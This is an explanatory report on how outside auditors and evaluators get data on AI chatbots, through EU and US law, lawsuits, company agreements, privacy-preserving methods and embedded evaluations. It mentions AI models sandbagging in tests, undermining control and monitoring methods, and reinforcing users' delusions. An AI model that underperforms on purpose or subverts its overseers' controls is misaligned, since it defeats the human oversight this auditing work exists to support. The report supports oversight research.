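For example, a researcher might want to know how often ChatGPT reinforces delusions in the EU. The most direct approach would be to request the text of a random sample of conversations. Some of these would contain intimate health information, so the researcher would have to show that less intrusive data couldn't answer the question. It might be easier to justify asking for weekly totals from the classifiers that OpenAI already uses to look for signs of psychosis, broken down by country and model, along with its tests of their accuracy. The researcher would then depend on OpenAI's definitions, and the totals would describe users' symptoms and not ChatGPT's replies. A good compromise could be to ask OpenAI to run the researcher's own classifier on its servers and release only the totals. OpenAI might object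 to any of these requests on the ground that they concern chat and not search.

A company can also challenge its designation. Zalando and Amazon both lost in the EU's General Court, and both have appealed. Suing doesn't necessarily delay a company's obligations. Peers notes that Amazon won a temporary order delaying its duty to publish advertising data, but the higher court overturned it.

### The AI Act's evaluation powers

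The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models whether or not the product built on them is a search engine, but it gives outside researchers far less access to data than the DSA does. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, compared the two laws and found that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no access to data. They criticised the DSA for offering too little to journalists and campaign groups, and asked lawmakers to extend both laws.

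The AI Act gives access to the Commission instead. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to check whether its provider has followed the rules or to investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. An outside auditor can take part only if the Commission appoints them. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to its model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

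The Act mentions only access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". On 12 March 2026 the Commission published draft rules that specify this access further. According to Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, the rules would let the Commission ask for a model's weights, inspect the computers that run it, and demand every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission could also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

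On paper, this access exceeds Charnock and colleagues' highest level. Uuk welcomes the list because it reduces the risk of long legal disputes over which tools are "appropriate". As evidence that evaluators need more than an API, he cites the non-profit METR, which reported that its tests of OpenAI's o3 could have missed deliberate underperformance.

Uuk objects that the draft sets no minimum length for an evaluation, so the Commission could allow too little time for a complex model. He adds that it doesn't clearly entitle evaluators to a version without safety measures, and that it contains no duty to publish the findings. Uuk proposes that the Commission release a summary with trade secrets removed, and that researchers and civil society groups be able to submit evidence. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so it can be expected to ask for more. But the point about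 publication is hard to dismiss, because if the Commission keeps its results to itself, outsiders will know that an evaluation took place but not what it found.

These powers also concern models more than their users. Uuk's list of kinds of access does not include records of conversations. Evaluators might get these records by claiming the same access that employees have, since some employees can presumably query the logs, but a provider could object that the logs have little to do with evaluating a model. The DSA is the better legal basis for studying real use, and the AI Act is better for studying what a model can do.

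### What United States law offers

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. Senators proposed one for social media in 2021, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed it. Outsiders have to use laws written for other purposes. California's privacy law lets residents request a copy of their personal data, which they can then donate to researchers. Journalists can use freedom of information laws to get records from government agencies, but not from companies.

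Government agencies can demand more. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, asking how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The companies send their answers to the agency, which decides what to make public.

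The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. The bill was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators inside a company could notice things they would not have thought to request in writing, such as an internal test that the company ran and then ignored. But academics and journalists would get no new right to data, and the public would depend on what the evaluators could disclose.

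### Twenty million chat logs in a copyright case

The largest set of chatbot conversations that outsiders have forced a company to hand over came from a copyright lawsuit. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles for ordinary users. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery.

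The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, from consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024. It later objected to handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it and produce only conversations related to the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She refused to reconsider in December, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

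OpenAI's main objection was privacy. It said that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to the case, and that the people who wrote them had never expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. It also argued that whole conversations reveal more than single exchanges. The judges accepted that users had a privacy interest but thought it was adequately protected because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see what remained. Stein added that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police tap.

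The privacy objection is serious, since removing names doesn't make a conversation about someone's divorce anonymous. The claim about relevance is weaker, because calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles also requires the conversations in which it didn't. Wang also pointed out that conversations without copying could matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. An auditor who received only the results of a company's keyword search couldn't calculate such a rate either, and would have to trust the company's choice of keywords.

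The 20 million conversations are a better sample than donation or open logs can supply. If a chatbot does something in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of that size should contain about 2,000 examples. But the sample leaves out business customers, every model released since November 2024, and probably most of the conversations that users had deleted.

Few auditors can use this route. They need a lawsuit in which the logs are relevant to a legal claim, and enough money to keep litigating. In this case, getting the order took almost two years. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts may use the logs only for the litigation, so they couldn't publish a study of delusions, for example, even if they found thousands of cases in the logs. Other people learn only what appears in public filings or comes out at trial.

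The case also affected people whose conversations were not in the sample. In May 2025 Wang had ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI had to do this until late September. A ChatGPT user tried to join the case to object, but Wang denied his request.

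## Getting data from the company by agreement

Legal requests and lawsuits can take years, so many auditors negotiate with the company instead. An agreement can also cover data that no law entitles outsiders to see. But the company chooses and prepares the data it shares, so the auditor has to check whether the data are complete and accurate.

### Facebook's shared-links dataset

In 2018 Facebook was trying to win back trust after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of users. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), Mark Zuckerberg promoted a plan to give academics data on how people interacted with posts and links, so they could study misinformation. The academics got the data through a new consortium called Social Science One.

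According to an addendum by Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) to their study *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, the dataset covered every web address that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. For each address, it gave the number of views, clicks, shares, comments and reactions, broken down by attributes such as age, gender, country and political leaning. The table had about ten trillion cells.

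In a table that detailed, a small count could reveal what one person had clicked on. Facebook therefore added random noise to the counts, so that a true count of 112 might appear as 96 or 131. Because the noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, it mostly cancels out over many cells, and researchers who know its size can allow for it.

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left American users with no detectable political leaning out of the data it gave researchers. These users made up about half of its users in the country. Researchers had been publishing studies based on the data for two years. Facebook apologised to about three dozen of them on a monthly call, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Data from other countries were unaffected.

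Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error when he noticed that the dataset didn't match Facebook's August report on widely viewed content. Without that second source, studies using the flawed data might have continued for years.

Allen and colleagues had come close to finding the error themselves when they compared Facebook's data with browsing records from Nielsen, a market research company. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in Facebook's data for December 2018, but 7% in Nielsen's records for the same links. They couldn't tell whether the gap was an error or a harmless difference between the sources, such as more phone use in one of them. In the corrected data that Facebook later supplied, the figure was also 7%.

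The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which fits the company's explanation that it was a technical mistake. The 100-share minimum, which everyone knew about, distorted the data more. It inflated fake news's share of clicks because people share fake news publicly more often than other links with the same number of views. In Nielsen's records of all links that people reached from Facebook, fake news made up only 2.5% of clicks. Auditors should therefore check for deliberate exclusions as well as accidental ones.

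Buntain, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that the researchers should have demanded more evidence that the data were valid. An auditor can ask for a written list of every filter the company applied, and compare the total numbers of users and records with figures the company has published elsewhere. For a chatbot, the auditor could also compare the supplied data with transcripts that users have donated. Donors aren't typical users, so the two won't match exactly, but the company should be able to explain a large gap in, for example, conversation length or language.

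### Transluce's mental health evaluation

Some agreements give researchers more than a dataset. Facebook, for example, let academics help design experiments on its users around the 2020 US election. The main example for chatbots is Transluce's August 2026 evaluation of responses to suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users write more like real people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to compare their consumer apps with their APIs.

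The 157 simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants, or about four per user with each variant. Eight developers had released the models between May 2024 and July 2026. Every model talked with the same simulated users, so Transluce could compare models in a way it couldn't with real logs, where no two people have the same conversation.

Automated judges, models that score text against a written rubric, then graded the conversations for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, including people from the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate these behaviours. Seven have well-understood effects on people in crisis. The other seven are more exploratory, and it is less clear whether they do harm. Transluce checked the judges and the simulated users using human labels, automated diagnostics and the companies' anonymised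 data.

The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions far less than older models did and directed users to human support much more often. Many of the remaining problems arose when models treated the user's situation as a practical task. A model might help write a farewell note, or a story whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. Transluce calls the creative writing a grey area, and a novelist could have good reasons to ask for the same thing. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that the Chinese models did worse overall, reinforcing delusions more and referring users to other people less often.

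Models increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. Axios describes models that told users to seek support but still supplied what they had asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply it with no warning, but an audit that counted only referrals would score such a reply as a success.

Transluce also found that, apart from banners listing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API. Kirgis and colleagues had found a large advantage for ChatGPT-4o's app, but Transluce could no longer test that model there. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and favored the API, which fits Transluce's result better. A finding across several companies doesn't rule out a large gap in one product, so someone auditing a single chatbot should still test its app. They also need the app to see the banners,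 which could give a user a hotline number even when the model's reply doesn't.

Transluce published two datasets. SimMH-Chat contains the transcripts, more than a million judging results, the simulated users' profiles and the rubrics. Anyone can read a conversation and dispute its score, or run the same simulated users against a newer model. MHUsage describes how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, without revealing who they are. Transluce also disclosed the working conditions, following the AEF-1 standard, and published a template of the agreement it signed with the three companies. The next auditor should be able to start negotiating from terms that three large companies have already accepted.

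Outsiders can't check MHUsage the way they can check SimMH-Chat. Transluce received only patterns, so it had to trust the companies to find the right conversations and describe them correctly. If one of them had accidentally left out half its users, as Facebook did, Transluce might not have been able to tell from the patterns.

Such an error could do only limited damage, because the companies' data shaped the simulated users but Transluce generated the scored conversations itself. Faulty data would have made the simulated users less realistic without changing what the models wrote to them. Even with accurate data, the simulated users may be less realistic for products such as Gemini and DeepSeek, because the data came only from users of ChatGPT and Claude.

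### Studying data that stay with the company

A person or a program has to read real conversations to measure what happens in them. Companies have good privacy reasons not to share these conversations outside the company, but auditors can learn from them in other ways. An audit can combine several of the methods below, for example by running an auditor's query in an enclave and adding noise to the answer.

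| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated summaries | Conversations | Descriptions of groups of similar conversations, with their sizes | The company's sample, and the models that read and describe it |
| Remote queries | Conversations and the auditor's questions | Totals and descriptions that the company has reviewed | That the company ran the questions as agreed and removed only what it said |
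| Secure enclaves | Encrypted records and an agreed program | The result and a signed statement of which program ran | The hardware, and the company's choice of records |
| Differential privacy | True counts | Counts with random noise | The true counts, and the company's statement of how much noise it added |
| Cryptographic proofs | Records that the company can no longer change, and an agreed calculation | The result and a proof that it is correct | That the records were genuine and complete to begin with |

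### Automated summaries

Anthropic built the best-documented system for summarising chats, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
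3. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

The analyst sees a map of topics and their sizes, and never reads a conversation. This helps find problems that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's staff used Clio to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which they couldn't have recognised from single conversations. Clio is also cheap to run, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

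To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but little evidence of how well it makes harder judgements, such as whether the chatbot flattered the user. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original paper did not validate Clio's answers to questions about the model's behaviour or users' emotions, and that people should not cite the paper's accuracy figures to support such answers.

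Clio doesn't guarantee privacy either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of the system on their own machines and recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted.

### Remote queries

With a remote query, the auditor writes the question and the company runs it on its own servers. This addresses the common complaint that companies choose the questions for their own reports on how people use their products. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate" these reports.

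In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups run their own studies through Anthropic Insights. They were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR. Each study went through several stages:

1. The group proposed research questions and turned them into questions that Claude could answer about a single conversation.
2. Anthropic ran these on WildChat, the public chat dataset, where the group could compare the answers with the conversations.
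3. The group revised its questions, and Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them.
4. Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.
5. Its staff read every description, removed or edited some, and sent the group the rest with reasons for each change.
6. The group had about 60 days to write up its results, which Anthropic checked for accuracy in how they described the method and data.

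The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The finding depends on how Claude classified the work, so it is weaker evidence than a count of topics would be. METR used Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI. It also tested Claude on tasks from an earlier study for which the actual times were known, and the estimates correlated with those times. Other auditors should use this check too, because it doesn't require access to anyone's conversations.

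Researchers could test a question on WildChat, but its users differ from Claude's. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data, and the errors were hard to notice because nobody could read the conversations behind them. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Anthropic may well have been right, but the Oxford group couldn't check because it had no transcripts.

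Anthropic edited or removed groups that accounted for 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study. It kept most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users got round its safeguards. The affected groups are a small share overall, but they might contain most of the evidence an auditor would need to study a rare behaviour, such as attempts to get past the safeguards.

The wording of a question matters most when the question is about harm. If it asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The descriptions can also exaggerate, for example by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore recommends against using these groups to measure how common a harm is. This advice suits a company that would rather not publish such numbers, but the technical reasons for it are sound. Two runs on the same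 data produce different groups, and each conversation can belong to only one group, even though roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

Anthropic suggests measuring how common a behaviour is by using questions with a fixed set of answers. To study delusions, an auditor could ask, "Does the assistant treat a delusional belief as true?", and allow the answers "yes", "no" and "the user voices no such belief". The auditor could also ask the company to mix in several hundred artificial conversations whose answers the auditor already knows. If Claude labelled only 60% of these correctly, the auditor would know not to accept the total as reported.

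The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, so Anthropic doesn't yet know how far it can expand the programme. Anthropic started with groups it already knew and left out business customers. METR's sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic also saw every question before running it. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that auditors need privacy too, and that an evaluation is hard to fully trust without it.

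Anthropic had a laboratory at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results. It failed, but it did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues think this test assumed too weak an attacker, and that outside researchers or people they know might have the motive and means to extract private details. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. The laboratory's failure provides some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out a better attack.

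### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees mathematically that any one person's records can have only a limited effect on what the company publishes. The limit is set by a number called epsilon (ε): adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e* to the power ε, where *e* is about 2.718. With an epsilon of 1, a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with someone's data as without it. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy. Anyone who sees the result can learn very little about whether a particular person is in the data, even if they know everyone else who is.

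For a simple count, the company can achieve this by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and has a sharp peak at zero. The amount of noise depends on epsilon and on how much one person can change the count:

- scale of the noise = (largest change one person can cause) / ε
- standard deviation of the noise = √2 × scale

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many conversations contain a certain harmful reply. Epsilon is 1, and one user can contribute up to 20 conversations. The noise then has a scale of 20 and a standard deviation of about 28, and 95% of the time it falls between −60 and +60. If the true count is 50, the company could easily publish anything from −10 to 110, and the auditor would learn almost nothing. An error of 60 in a true count of 50,000 is just over 0.1%, which makes no practical difference.

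Rare harms in small groups are therefore the hardest to study this way, though they are often what auditors care about most. Counting users instead of conversations helps, because one person can change the count by only 1. The standard deviation then falls to 1.4, and even a count of 50 becomes useful. The auditor learns how many people received such a reply, but not how often each of them did.

The company might also offer to protect single conversations instead of people, which would reduce the noise just as much. The auditor should examine such an offer closely, because someone with 20 conversations would have an effective epsilon of 20. That person's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 485 million, so the guarantee would give them almost no protection.

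If someone has 300 conversations, the limit of 20 per person means the company must ignore 280 of them. The count will then be too low, and the missing conversations will come from the heaviest users, who may be the most at risk. A higher limit would include more of their conversations but require more noise.

Each extra question also weakens the privacy guarantee. Ten counts about the same people, each with an epsilon of 1, have a combined epsilon of up to 10. To keep the total at 1, the company could give each count an epsilon of 0.1, but the standard deviation of the noise would then rise from 28 to about 283. Auditors should therefore decide which counts they need before asking for any.

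Written summaries are harder to protect than counts, because it isn't obvious how to add noise to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues give this as their reason for relying on several informal safeguards in Clio. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that provides a formal privacy guarantee for summaries of chats. The system uses a differentially private method to group conversations and describes each group using only keywords that many conversations share. An unusual conversation will contribute little to such a summary, which protects the user but may also hide a new kind of harm.

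### Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Differential privacy limits what the auditor can learn about individual users, but the company can still lie about the true count. Enclaves and cryptographic proofs can help prevent this.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted while a program works on it, so even the computer's owner can't read the data or alter the program. The company supplies encrypted conversations, and the auditor supplies a classifier that the company has inspected. The enclave releases the classifier's totals along with a signed statement identifying the program that produced them. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the company didn't swap the classifier for one that gives more favorable results. Some AI chips have this feature, so the program can be a language model.

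Researchers have broken several enclave designs, and breaking one is easier with physical access to the machine. In an audit, the person with that access often works for the company being audited. The machine would be safer in an independent data centre, if the company agreed to send encrypted records there. Some people also use "enclave" to mean a secure room or remote desktop where approved researchers can work with records but can't take them away. Researchers there can read the records directly and notice strange data, but the company has to trust them with whatever they read.

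A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on special hardware. An audit could use one as follows:

1. Each day, the company publishes a digital fingerprint of its logs. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered a single record.
2. The auditor and the company agree on a calculation, such as the share of conversations that a certain classifier flags.
3. The company runs the calculation and produces a mathematical proof that it gives the reported answer for the records with that fingerprint.
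4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing any of the records.

In practice, producing the proof takes far more computing power than the calculation itself. This makes it better suited to verifying a total of labels the company has already stored than to verifying a large model's rereading of millions of conversations. The auditor would then need another way to check that the labels are right.

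The company could also leave records out before it makes the fingerprint. Users can detect this if the company builds the fingerprint so that each of them can check whether their own conversations are included. If half of all users were missing, the chance that ten randomly chosen users would all find their records would be 1 in 1,024. But volunteers aren't a random sample. Facebook's error affected only people with no detectable political leaning, so ten politically active volunteers would probably have found nothing wrong. An auditor should recruit as varied a group as possible and include a few test accounts with little activity.

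## Independence, confidentiality and the right to publish

An auditor can have accurate data and still not be free to report the findings. The agreement with the company determines what auditors may report, who does the work, how long they have and whom they may talk to. These terms matter most for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and can see more than other outsiders, but only for as long as the company lets them in. In 2026 leading AI companies promised to host embedded evaluators, then disagreed with some of the evaluators about the terms.

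Any of these terms can distort a finding, even if nobody is dishonest.

| Term | What to settle | How it can distort a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who picks the auditor and approves individual staff | The company can pass over people it expects to be harsh |
| Payment | Who pays for staff and computing | An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to soften this report |
| Conflicts of interest | Shares, other business and personal ties | The auditor may give the company the benefit of the doubt without noticing |
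| Scope | Which models, records and questions | A true answer about one part can sound like an answer about the whole |
| Duration | How long the work lasts, and who can extend it | The auditor checks what is quick to check |
| Staff interviews | Whom the auditor may talk to, and who else is present | Approved staff may not know about a problem, or may not mention it in front of a manager |
| Redaction | What the company may remove, and who settles disputes | Readers may get the conclusion without the evidence |
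| Publication | Who decides whether and when the report comes out | Bad reports may never appear, or appear after the product has changed |
| Retaliation | What the company may do after a bad report | Auditors and employees may keep quiet to protect themselves |

### The Hugging Face inquiry

Three researchers conducted the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. They had six days and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model. Goyal and colleagues add that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report.

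These terms limit what the inquiry could prove. The researchers had no guaranteed right to follow up on anything they noticed outside the seven questions. Without the main model, they couldn't recreate the situation to see how often the model would do the same thing. The inquiry could test OpenAI's account of one incident, but its findings are weak evidence about the risk of another.

The alternative might have been no outside inquiry. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger SB 53, California's reporting law for AI companies, because the law has a narrow definition of "critical safety incident", centered on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

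### What companies promised in September

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he said the evaluators should check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

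On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that depends on their findings.
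2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and working conditions, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them. Evaluators also have funding they can count on in such cases.
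5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The third condition leaves a large gap, because a company could describe almost anything about how it trains a model as intellectual property.

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. AEF-1 is a set of terms for outside evaluations, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, and its early adopters included Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. If evaluators all report their working conditions against the same standard, readers can compare those conditions more easily. But disclosing poor conditions doesn't improve them, and the signatories say far more work is necessary.

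### The dispute over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. By October, the companies were negotiating over how much editorial control to give up. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

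Both measures would make leaks less likely but would also hinder the audit. Employees may be less candid if a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies would make it harder to compare them, and there are already few qualified evaluators. Another person told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be necessary for judging how risky a model is. The company and the evaluator can then both have a legitimate claim, and someone has to decide between them.

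Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic had also taken on SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes some of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its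 models. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted content.

These terms are much closer to the open letter than the Hugging Face inquiry's terms were. Fixed categories make it harder for a company to remove something just because it is embarrassing. An auditor would still need to know how Anthropic interprets the categories, since a "detail of model design" could be a single number or most of a chapter.

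### When the evidence is missing from the report

METR published a large assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

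Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, which is broader than the categories it announced in October. The work had begun in August, so an older agreement may have applied.

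METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they relied heavily on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't verify the conclusions, but they can see where they are relying on METR's judgement. Without the right to disclose redactions, METR could have published the same conclusions and left readers thinking they had seen all the evidence.

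The assessment also shows why an outsider might accept such terms. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

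The difference matters because a factor of two was close to a threshold Anthropic had set. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, so no outsider could have found the problem by reading the public version.

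### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors.

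Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo is to test:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training. Apollo would also get access to relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems, and to researchers who could explain them.

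Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on training and the other on the remaining claims. The reports will also list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers OpenAI's agreement to them essential.

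The rules on interviews are stricter. OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

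Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI confirms this, Apollo can report it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo has to find the gap in the logs, which may be outside its scope. Otherwise it can report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said, without telling readers what it was. OpenAI has a fair reason to want some check, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But an evaluator could address that by labelling the information as unconfirmed, without letting OpenAI decide whether the public hears it.

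NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

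Less than three weeks after the announcement, the two sides were arguing publicly about scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed Apollo had spoken out during the discussions. Nightingale sided with Apollo and said the access was insufficient to test the four claims.

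Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the agreement. OpenAI's announcement said "selected" models and "relevant" data, which can honestly be read either way. But if Meinke's description is right, Apollo can't assess most of what it set out to. Records from one part of one model's training provide no direct evidence of how other models behaved when OpenAI's staff used them. If Apollo then reported that it had found no subversion, the statement could be true and still mislead anyone who remembered the four claims. An agreement should therefore list the models, dates and records it covers.

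### What the other three agreed

Transluce had less time than Apollo but published its terms in more detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the individual staff and pays for computing, but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Any auditor could usefully copy this last condition, because a list of refusals shows readers what the auditor wanted to examine but couldn't.

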